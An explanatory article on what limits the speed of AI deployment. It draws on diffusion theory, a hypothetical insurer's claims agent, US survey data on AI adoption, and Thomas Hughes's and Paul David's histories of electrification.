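# What sets the pace of AI deployment: bottlenecks, disputed meanings and forecasts

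## What lies between a capable AI model and its widespread use?

AI deployment is the move of artificial intelligence from research into everyday use. An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. The best-known kind, the large language model, reads and writes text and computer code. A model may be able to summarise medical records years before many hospitals let it do so, and people may never hand over some tasks that models do well. Economists, historians, sociologists and forecasters have studied this gap and disagree about what determines its length. The answer matters for planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that policies built for rapid deployment may come too early, while policies that assume slow adoption may leave risks poorly managed.

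### The chain from invention to diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path to widespread use into four stages. They adapted these from diffusion-of-innovations theory, which dates back to the sociologist Everett Rogers and explains how new practices spread. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that people and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision by one person, team or firm to start using a technology. *Diffusion* is its spread through a population or economy, including the changes people and organisations make to use it, which can extend to the structure of firms, social norms and the law.

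Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the scheme with an example from law. The next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on that model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

Narayanan, in the slides of a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives each stage its own measure and its own limits on speed:

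| Stage | What comes out of it | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Methods and capabilities | Benchmarks (standard tests for models) | Herding, as researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Products and applications | Uplift studies (how much a tool improves people's work) | The "last mile" from demonstration to working product; the gap between capability and reliability |
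| Adoption | Early use | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Diffusion | Adaptation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations; laws and norms |

The stages can run at different speeds because different people do the work in each and face different delays. A better training run at a laboratory, for example, does not shorten the time a hospital's doctors need to learn a new routine. Speeds also differ between sectors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and training.

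A company that already runs a popular chatbot can now give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) contrasts this with the internet of the 1990s, when people heard about the technology, tried it at work and waited for prices to fall, so they had some practice before they bought a connection. Today they have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that instant access has made diffusion only slightly faster, although it feels dramatically faster. They also point out that AI developers have begun to help with the later steps of deployment. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them fit its models into their operations.

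### An insurer and its claims agent

To see how much work the later stages involve, suppose that a mid-sized insurer selling motor and home policies wants an AI agent to settle claims. An agent is a model connected to other software so that it can carry out a task of many steps with little human help. *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, by Lawson, Wang and Hopkins, dates the first pilot projects for such products to early 2025 and real use in claims processing to the middle of that year. *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*, an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, describes agents that read emails and scanned forms, extract the facts relevant to cover, apply the policy's rules and pass exceptions to human adjusters, the staff who assess claims. Many of these agents can also trigger a payment.

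Even if a new model reads a thousand closed claim files and reaches the same settlement as the insurer's best adjusters in nearly all of them, the insurer still cannot use it to settle a live claim.

Somebody first has to build a product around the model. The product needs a limit on what it may pay, a record of its reasons and a way to hand over files it cannot resolve. The test on closed files also overstates how well the model will perform, because a closed file is complete, while a live claim may arrive with a blurred photograph and half the form empty. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, quotes their real example of such a drop in medicine. A tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed highly accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors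 with false alerts.

The agent also needs the insurer's records. The policy wording may be in one system, the photographs in another and the customer's earlier claims in a database older than the web. Some of what adjusters know isn't in any system, such as which garages inflate their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this kind of tacit knowledge, which a model cannot learn by reading because nobody has written it down.

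Meanwhile the insurer and the vendor have to agree on a contract. Besides the price, which is the easiest term to settle, the contract must cover what the vendor may do with customers' data, what happens when it replaces the model with a newer one that behaves differently, and who bears the loss if the agent pays a fraudulent claim or refuses a valid one. A manager at the insurer has to answer for those errors to customers and to the regulator. The association of US state insurance regulators has developed a tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems, and twelve states were piloting it as of March 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

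Once the insurer signs, it has adopted the agent. It might start by using it on claims for cracked windscreens in one region. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on AI in large companies, cites Rogers's finding that most failures come after the decision to adopt, while an organisation is putting the technology into practice or deciding whether to keep it. One difficulty is that the adjusters' jobs change. An adjuster who used to decide forty routine claims a day now reviews the ten unusual ones, which is harder and requires different training and targets. The company also has to find another way to teach trainees, who used to learn on the routine claims.

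Customers also have to accept the software's decisions. Few will object to being paid quickly, but those whose claims are refused may well demand a human being, and if enough of them do, the insurer will need many of its adjusters back. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' use of ChatGPT, describes adoption more generally as "only the beginning of deployment". Firms still have to discover uses, reorganise their work and make what economists call complementary investments, or spending on the data, training and new procedures that a technology needs before it pays off.

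The insurer's live claims also show the vendor which documents the agent handles badly, so it can repair the product, and the model's developer may train the next version on the failures. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, this feedback is a further reason for slowness, because the early stages cannot get far ahead of the late ones. *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with AlphaZero and Waymo. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed about three hours of training against itself to become better at chess than any human. Waymo's self-driving cars took some twenty years to develop, with painstaking trials on real roads at each stage. Claims handling probably lies between the two. The insurer can rerun the agent on old files as often as it likes, but those files don't show how an angry customer would have reacted to a different decision.

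That argument is weaker for work that a computer can check by itself. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a developer can improve a coding model a long way without waiting for customers. *Lab vs. Life* notes that people who expect fast progress make this point and add that general skills learned on such tasks might carry over to other fields.

### Deployment trajectories and bottlenecks

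A technology's *deployment trajectory* is the path it takes over time in who uses it, for what, how intensively and under what rules. Counts of users capture only part of this. Of two insurers that buy the same agent, one could have it draft letters that an adjuster checks and signs, while the other could let it pay claims of up to $2,000 without human review. Both would count as users in a survey on whether insurers use AI in claims. PYMNTS cites survey data in which 88% of US auto insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it, a group that could include a company with no working system.

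Writers use the word "deployment" for different events. When Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion", they mean by deployment that a capability has become available in a product. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a later event. This review for RAND, a US policy research organisation, was mostly drafted by language models under human direction. It separates three events: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it; its integration into widely used products or workflows, which the review calls operational deployment; and the start of measurable effects on, for example, productivity and jobs. Forecasters often misunderstand one another because they have different events in mind. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030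 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

A *bottleneck* is a step whose slowness limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose that the insurer's agent can assess 5,000 claims a day, that company rules require a person to approve every payment, and that the approvers can get through 400. The insurer then settles 400 claims a day. A model ten times as fast would leave it at 400. If the company waives approval for small claims, the number rises until it meets the next limit, which might be the complaints desk. (The historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient", for a lagging part that holds back a growing system, expresses a related idea.)

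So a large improvement in one step can have a small effect on the total. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find AI speeding up parts of a workflow that were unlikely to be bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made those parts quick. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept this point but complain that discussion tends to stop there. They ask whether drug testing itself could become faster, for instance by using simulation or redesigning the regulator's procedures.

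Some bottlenecks are technical, meaning that better engineering would remove them. For example, an AI agent may misread handwriting, or an old claims database may be unable to exchange data with it. Others are non-technical and lie in organisations, rules and attitudes, such as a contract that nobody will sign, a regulation, or a workforce without the right training. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, which draws on interviews with bodies that help firms take up AI, lists mostly non-technical obstacles, including doubt about the return on investment, a shortage of skills, uncertainty about regulation, and changes to business culture and practice that managers tend to underestimate. It also lists poor data, which is harder to classify because engineers have to clean up the records but somebody has to decide to pay for the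 work.

Reliability is even harder to place on one side of the line. Suppose that the agent settles two claims in every hundred wrongly. Engineers can treat that error rate as a technical problem, measuring it and trying to reduce it, though they may need better measurements than they have. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors have proposed that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. But no measurement can settle whether two in a hundred is too many. Missy Cummings of George Mason University drew the same distinction at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), between risk, which people measure, and safety, a social construct of agreed levels of acceptable risk. The insurer might tolerate two errors in a hundred on windscreens and none on house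 fires. A regulator might insist that software do better than the adjusters it replaces, or might be satisfied if every customer can appeal to a person.

The insurer can therefore wait for a model that makes fewer mistakes, or it can limit the harm from each mistake with a payment ceiling and a quick appeal. A more capable model lowers the error rate, but it does not by itself change the rate that the regulator, the board and the customers will accept, though a long record of good results might.

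### Two accounts of what sets the pace

There are two main accounts of how AI will spread. One holds that firms, professions, regulators and the public change slowly, and that AI will spread about as fast as they do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold this view, expect transformative economic effects to take decades even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. The other holds that a sufficiently capable system will overcome the obstacles. In Sarma and colleagues' summary of the case for rapid diffusion, such a system could adapt itself to each workplace and help with its own installation. Kapoor and colleagues call this second view technological determinism, which generally means the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society must follow. "Determinist" is mostly a word that critics apply to other people, and *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong*, an essay on the term,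 places it in a "large lexicon of academic insults". The label does not show that the view is mistaken. Whether a more capable agent would get our imaginary insurer past its regulator, or would only solve its handwriting problem, depends on the details of those obstacles.

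## How far and how fast has AI spread?

Testing either account requires measurements, but published estimates of the share of US businesses that use AI range from about a quarter to more than three quarters, mostly because surveys count different things. *Breadth* is how many people or firms have used AI. *Depth* is how much of their work it does. *Effect* is what has changed as a result, for example in output or jobs.

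### The Census Bureau's count of firms

The largest regular measurement of AI adoption is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (Census Bureau, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels of roughly 200,000. The Bureau surveys a different panel every two weeks, and contacts each business every twelve weeks for a year. The sample represents all US businesses with employees, except farms. Only about 20,000 businesses, or one in ten, reply in each round, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. The Bureau adjusts its results for the businesses that do not reply.

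From September 2023, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau changed the quoted phrase to "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounting and administration, and the measured rate jumped to about 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses that the old question had missed, so the results from before and after the change don't form one continuous series.

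AI use has risen fairly steadily under the broader question. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Bureau's releases, puts it at 17.3% of firms in the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. The Bureau then reworded the question again to say "Super Intelligence", and the figures for the next two rounds were 24.2% and 25.0%.

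Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six survey rounds up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 21.1% of firms with five to nine. The rate was slightly higher, at 23.3%, for firms with one to four employees. Use also varies by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use in May was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and around 14% in retail.

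Willison was updating a September 2025 chart in which the asset manager Apollo used the same survey to suggest that AI adoption by large companies was starting to fall. Under the survey's new question, large companies' adoption rate then rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October, so a few weak rounds of this survey are poor evidence of a turning point.

### Why executives report so much more use

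Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The Census Bureau's figure for US firms that winter was 18%.

Intermediate measurements help explain the gap. Allen compares the two surveys with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individual workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reweights the Census results by the number of people each firm employs.

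| US survey, winter of 2025–26 | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm used AI in the last two weeks | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Executives, language models only | Workers whose firm uses a language model | 54% |
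| Executives, any AI | Workers whose firm uses any kind of AI | 78% |

The Census Bureau's headline figure gives every firm equal weight, and 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees. Those firms employ only about a quarter of the workforce, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees employ over half. The US executives' figure weights firms by employment, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere. Allen thinks differences in the samples and the unit of counting are probably the biggest reason for the gap. But weighting the Census results by employment raises them only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap with the executives' 78%.

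Differences in the survey questions must account for much of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list to tick that included text generation, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A factory with a few robots and no chatbot could count as a user. Counting only language models lowers the figure to 54%. A list may also remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. In Europe, where the main survey lists eight technologies, five times as many firms report using AI for some purpose as report using it in production. The St. Louis Fed calculated that if US firms followed the European pattern, 34% would have been using AI in early 2025, yet only 17% said they were when the Bureau broadened its question later that year. Its economists suspect that a single general question still misses a good deal of AI use.

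The surveys also differ in who answers them. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know best what their firms do, whereas the Census form often goes to someone more junior. About one in ten Census respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI. But executives' answers may also be biased because, as Allen points out, they may feel pressure to present their firms as efficient users of AI. Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of businesses that have adopted AI and treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it.

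### Use at home and at work

Individuals have taken up AI faster than firms. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports results from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The share of adults who use generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, and the share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. A Census Bureau household survey puts use at work higher, at about 55%, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*

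Some consumer surveys show much steeper growth. PPC Land (2026) reports that weekly use of AI chatbots among US adults rose from 52% to 65% between February and May 2026, in polls of about 1,000 people by Edison Research at SSRS. The rise is too large to be sampling error alone. The 65% figure is also hard to reconcile with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which only 62% used generative AI at all that May. Edison Research tracks chatbots by brand, and naming the brands may prompt more people to say yes.

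### How much of the work AI does

Many of these users do not use AI much. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* finds that nearly 90% of people who use generative AI do so every week, but only a quarter do so every day. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 28% did not use it at all in a typical week, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. Average use among British executives, the only group surveyed twice, rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

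The best series on depth covers hours of work. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives these figures from the Real-Time Population Survey:

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

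In the latest figures, averaged across all workers, AI assists with about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week and saves a little over 50 minutes. The savings in the last row are the least certain figures because workers estimate them themselves. Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of the share of weekly users' hours that AI assists, which rose only from about 15% to 16%. Most of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users.

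AI use is also limited within jobs. Bick and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI's help by most of the workers who performed them. Technical suitability explained only part of the pattern. Based on a common measure of what AI can do, 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use it, but 16.8% did. The researchers suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of errors limit use in this kind of work. They also found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that workers will use it more widely within their jobs as they gain experience.

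Similarly, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about, such as finance and customer service.

Agents make depth of use harder to measure. An agent that works through claim files overnight may do a lot of work without adding to anyone's hours of use. The Census Bureau's question gave "virtual agents" as one of several examples of AI, so a firm could answer yes without using any, and the executives' list did not include them. Spending on tokens, the units of text developers charge for, would be a better measure. Allen notes that heavy token use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI, but that researchers have only begun to study such use.

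### What has changed so far

Most firms report no effect from AI yet. In *Firm Data on AI*, more than 90% of executives said that AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said the same of productivity, measured as sales per employee. These percentages include firms that do not use AI. But even if all of them reported no effect, about five in six of the firms that use AI must also have reported no effect on productivity.

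The average reported gain in productivity was 0.29% over the three years. The figure is approximate because executives chose among five broad answers and the researchers then assigned a value to each, such as 2.5% for a small gain. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) quotes a more recent and higher estimate from the Bank of England's November 2026 Monetary Policy Report, in which British firms put the gain at around 0.5% over three years. The British part of *Firm Data on AI* drew on the same panel of firms and gave a figure below 0.3%, so the reported effect may have nearly doubled in a year from a very low base.

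The Census Bureau's data on jobs also show little change. Tabarrok notes that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had raised their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had lowered it and 95.7% reported no change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find some evidence of effects on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They think AI's overall effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

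Executives expect this to change. They predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%. US employees, asked the same questions, expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

### Is AI the fastest-spreading technology ever?

Measured by the share of people who use it, AI may be spreading faster than earlier technologies. Verasight, a polling company, found that 64% of US adults had used AI in the past month around the start of 2026, and calculated that AI had spread about twice as fast as television in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones in the 1990s. Economists most often compare AI with the personal computer. Bick, Blandin and Deming first estimated that nearly 40% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT launched. The Harvard Gazette (2024) compared this with 20%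 for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer after three. Bick, Blandin and Deming's later publications give 45% for August 2024.

The result depends on the starting date. Bick and colleagues count from each technology's first mass-market product, and they treat ChatGPT as that product for generative AI. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) notes that 25% of workers used computers in 1984, fourteen years after Intel's microprocessor. Counting from the underlying invention makes the spread of computers look much slower, but it would also make generative AI's spread look slower, since language models existed for years before ChatGPT. New technologies have tended to spread faster over time, as Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* points out, so a record for the latest one is less surprising than it sounds.

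In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison with personal computers because it doesn't account for hours of use or cost. A personal computer was expensive, while anyone with a browser can try a chatbot for free. A survey can count someone as a user for typing one question into ChatGPT, which takes much less commitment than buying a computer did in 1983.

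The objection about price is now weaker, at least for businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half the customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US firms, and its spending data do not show how much each one uses what it buys. Still, Carollo and colleagues find that the companies that develop AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the US software industry's output, which would be unlikely if people only wanted AI when it was free.

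The objection about hours has held up better. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the published version of Bick and colleagues' study, reports that in late 2024, 27% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday. A year later the daily figure was 12%. A fair comparison would also need the hours workers spent at their computers in 1984. If a typical user spent half the working day at one, computers were already used for more of the country's work that year, three years after their launch, than generative AI was in 2026.

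## What does the history of large technical systems say about growth and delay?

Electric power provides a longer record of how fast a technology spreads than the personal computer does. US factories used their first electric motors in 1883, but motors did not drive half of the country's factory machinery until about 1919. The historian Thomas Hughes studied how technologies grow and why they stall, mainly through the case of electricity. *Networks of Power* (1983) compares electricity supply in the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1930, and his essay *The Evolution of Large Technological Systems* (1987) generalizes from that history.

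Hughes treated electricity as a *large technical system*, a network of equipment, organisations, laws and skills that works as a whole. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) includes in the system not only turbines and high-voltage grids but also the management of utilities, university departments of electrical engineering, investment banks, regulators and public opinion. An excellent generator may therefore sit idle because a bank will not lend or a town council will not allow digging in the road.

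### How large systems grow

Hughes divided the growth of a system into overlapping phases. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) lists them as invention; development; innovation; a long phase of growth, competition and consolidation; and technology transfer. Thomas Edison's laboratory invented a practical lamp and then developed the generators, cables and switches it needed. Innovation, which for Hughes includes manufacturing, selling and servicing the product, came in 1882, when Edison began selling electricity from a station in Manhattan. Companies then competed, merged and extended their networks. Technology transfer means taking the system to another place, and it can happen during any of the other phases.

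*System builders* are the people or firms that make the parts fit together and extend the system's reach. Inventors tend to lead at first, and managers and financiers later. Much of a system builder's work has little to do with machinery. Elmer Sperry, an American inventor whom Hughes studied, seldom found an established manufacturer willing to give up products it had already invested money and skill in, so he often had to set up a company as well as design a device.

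Hughes borrowed the term *reverse salient* from military history, where it describes a section of an advancing front line that has fallen behind the rest. He found "bottleneck" too rigid, because the parts of a system advance unevenly and progress in one can leave another behind. His example is the gyrocompass, Sperry's best-known invention. In the second half of the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors. Both disturbed the magnetic compass, which had worked well enough on wooden ships. Naval guns also gained range, so the same compass error made a shell miss by more. The compass now held back the whole ship because other parts had changed. Money from the arms race paid for research, and by the eve of the First World War Sperry and others had introduced the gyrocompass, which uses the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism.

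Before inventors could do this, somebody had to turn the general complaint that warships steered and aimed badly into a question an engineer could answer: how can a ship find north without a magnet? Hughes called such a question a *critical problem*. He thought much of the skill of inventors and managers lay in defining critical problems well, and that once defined, these problems attract money and talent because people can see what a solution would be worth.

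The last of his terms for growth is *load factor*, the average output of a system over a period divided by its maximum output. An electric lighting company that needs 1,000 kilowatts of generating capacity for the early evening but supplies only 200 on average has a load factor of 20%, and its customers pay for machinery that is mostly idle. If it finds daytime customers who raise the average to 400 kilowatts without raising the peak, the load factor doubles and the machinery cost per unit of electricity halves. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that Edison's company encouraged the use of motors for this reason, since workshops ran by day and lamps by night. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept in technology studies, explains the size of modern grids the same way, since a company that covers a wide area can combine customers who need power at different hours.

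### Direct current and the cost of distance

Edison's stations sent out direct current at about 110 volts. The power sent into a cable equals the voltage multiplied by the current, and the power lost as heat equals the square of the current multiplied by the cable's resistance. Sending 11 kilowatts at 110 volts takes a current of 100 amperes, which loses 1 kilowatt in a cable with a resistance of 0.1 ohms. Sending the same power at 1,100 volts takes 10 amperes and loses 10 watts.

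A company that cannot raise the voltage has to buy thicker copper cables to send power farther. Doubling a cable's length doubles its resistance, so the company must also double the cross-section to keep the loss the same, which takes four times as much copper in total.

Edison first tried to reduce the cost of copper by changing the lamp. A high-resistance filament gives the same light with less current, so the wires can be thinner. *Networks of Power* treats this as a model case of a critical problem, in which the high cost of copper was redefined as the need for a high-resistance filament that would last. Edison later saved more copper by rearranging the wiring, but a direct-current station could still serve customers economically only within about a mile. That range suited the middle of Manhattan, but it ruled out thinly populated suburbs and made distant waterfalls useless as a source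 of power.

Hughes argued that when engineers cannot correct a reverse salient within the existing system, their search for a solution may produce a rival system. In this case the rival was alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it near the customer, but the transformers of the day did not work with direct current. The American manufacturer George Westinghouse began selling alternating-current lighting systems in 1886.

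The new alternating-current system also had gaps, chiefly the lack of a practical motor, and direct-current companies already had customers with motors. Nikola Tesla patented an alternating-current motor in 1888, but it took years to become a standard product. In 1893, when a textile mill in South Carolina wanted power from a nearby river, Westinghouse's own company proposed direct current, according to Devine. The two systems eventually merged through rotary converters, which turn one kind of current into the other and let a utility feed its old direct-current districts from new alternating-current lines. The main components of this combined system were ready by about 1903, some seventeen years after Westinghouse's first sales.

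### London, Chicago and Berlin

Engineers in different countries could read the same journals and buy similar machines, but they built very different systems. According to Hughes, London in the early twentieth century had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations averaging a little over 5,000 kilowatts each. The utilities supplied electricity at 10 different frequencies and 24 different distribution voltages, so a Londoner's home and office might receive different kinds of electricity. Chicago had a single system with a few large stations, a high load factor and low prices.

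Hughes found no technical explanation for London's backwardness and attributed it to Parliament. Britain was strong in physics, its universities taught electrical engineering about as well as German and American ones, and London's small stations were well designed, some with imported equipment. But from 1882 a series of laws tied electricity supply to the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities, some of them medieval in origin. Local councils wanted to be able to regulate or buy the companies that served them, which was difficult if the power station was in one district and the customers in another. The Institution of Electrical Engineers, the profession's main body in Britain, objected that economics alone should set the limits of a supply area. Parliament eventually changed course and in 1926 created a national board to build a grid.

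In Chicago, Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, bought up competing companies and offered low prices to daytime customers such as streetcar lines. Berlin took a third course, which *Networks of Power* describes as coordination between technology and politics. Under an 1884 contract, the city let one private company, whose parent firm began by licensing Edison's patents, lay cables under the streets in return for a share of its income and the right to buy it. The city bought the company in 1915. This arrangement gave Berlin large, efficient stations like Chicago's, but with a much bigger role for the city government.

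Hughes called such local differences *technological style*. Geography can produce them too, and Hughes cites the economic historian Louis Hunter's study of American steamboats as an example. On the Mississippi, Robert Fulton tried to run boats like those on the Hudson, with deep hulls and efficient low-pressure engines. By 1818 local builders had beaten him with broad, shallow boats whose cruder high-pressure engines coped with mud and sandbars and burned cheap wood.

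London's experience counts against technological determinism, because better generators would not have united its electricity supply without a change in the law. It also shows that politics can slow a technology for decades without anyone opposing it, since the councils wanted electricity but wanted it under local control.

### Momentum and Hughes's middle position

A system that has grown large gains *momentum*, a resistance to change that comes from the capital, skills and interests invested in it. Owners want a return on their equipment, engineers have built careers on it, and schools train people to run it. Vannuccini and Prytkova distinguish momentum from path dependence, the economists' term for the way early accidents and choices limit later ones. Path dependence operates from the beginning, whereas a system acquires momentum once it is large.

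The concept allowed Hughes to take a position between technological determinism and the view that society decides what technology becomes, though he was close to the second view. He and the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch edited the 1987 book in which his essay appeared. Zachary (2014), in *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes*, describes the three as urging scholars to think of invention as socially constructed, meaning that the wider social world shapes it and is shaped by it. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a commentary on *Networks of Power*, describes his account as attributing a technology's course to both social pressures and the possibilities of the technical material. Physics therefore still matters in this account, since no legislation could have made it cheap to send low-voltage direct current fifty miles.

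Hughes added that a young system is fairly open to influence from laws, customers and rivals, but as it ages it does more to shape the people around it. A town council in 1885 could decide what kind of electricity company it wanted, but by 1935 its residents were arranging their homes and jobs around the supply they had. Determinism may seem plausible partly because most people encounter a technology when it is already well established.

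### Why factories waited for electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David looked at the users of new technology. American companies had spent heavily on computers, but the productivity statistics had barely moved, which puzzled many economists. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. The table shows the share of the power capacity driving US factory machinery that came from electric motors.

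| Year | Share from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | Just under 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

In the steam-powered factories Devine describes, one large engine turned steel or iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

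The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills a single motor drove over a thousand looms. This brought steadier and cleaner power, which mattered to printers and cloth makers, but the factory worked much as before. For a small workshop, electricity was usually cheaper than running a small, inefficient steam engine. Large factories had less reason to switch, since big steam engines were fairly efficient and the young utilities either charged a lot for large amounts of direct current or could not supply them. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* puts electricity's share of factory power below 5% in 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations.

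Engineers next divided the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, which was called group drive. Unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor, brought larger gains. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order in which materials moved through it. Workers could stop or move one machine without shutting down the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow switch before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing plants that still worked. An owner with a sound multi-storey factory full of shafts would have had to write off much of it to get the full benefit of unit drive. The change came quickly in the investment boom of the 1920s, when companies were building new factories anyway.

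Productivity followed the same timetable. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause more than a series of unrelated inventions. They also find that industries that electrified more got more output from their capital.

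Cheaper electricity and more expensive labour probably contributed to the surge along with redesigned factories. The price of electricity from regional utilities fell sharply in real terms after 1914–17, partly because state regulation had freed those companies from control by individual towns, the kind of control that kept London's supply fragmented. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, Congress then restricted it, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to reorganise work just as electricity made it easier. A correlation across industries in one decade cannot show how much each change contributed, and redesigned factories alone might have produced a later or smaller surge.

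David's case nevertheless supports one part of the slow account of AI. A factory could buy a good motor long before it could use the motor well, because the benefit depended on what surrounded it. (Economists find a similar need for complementary investment in firms that buy AI today.)

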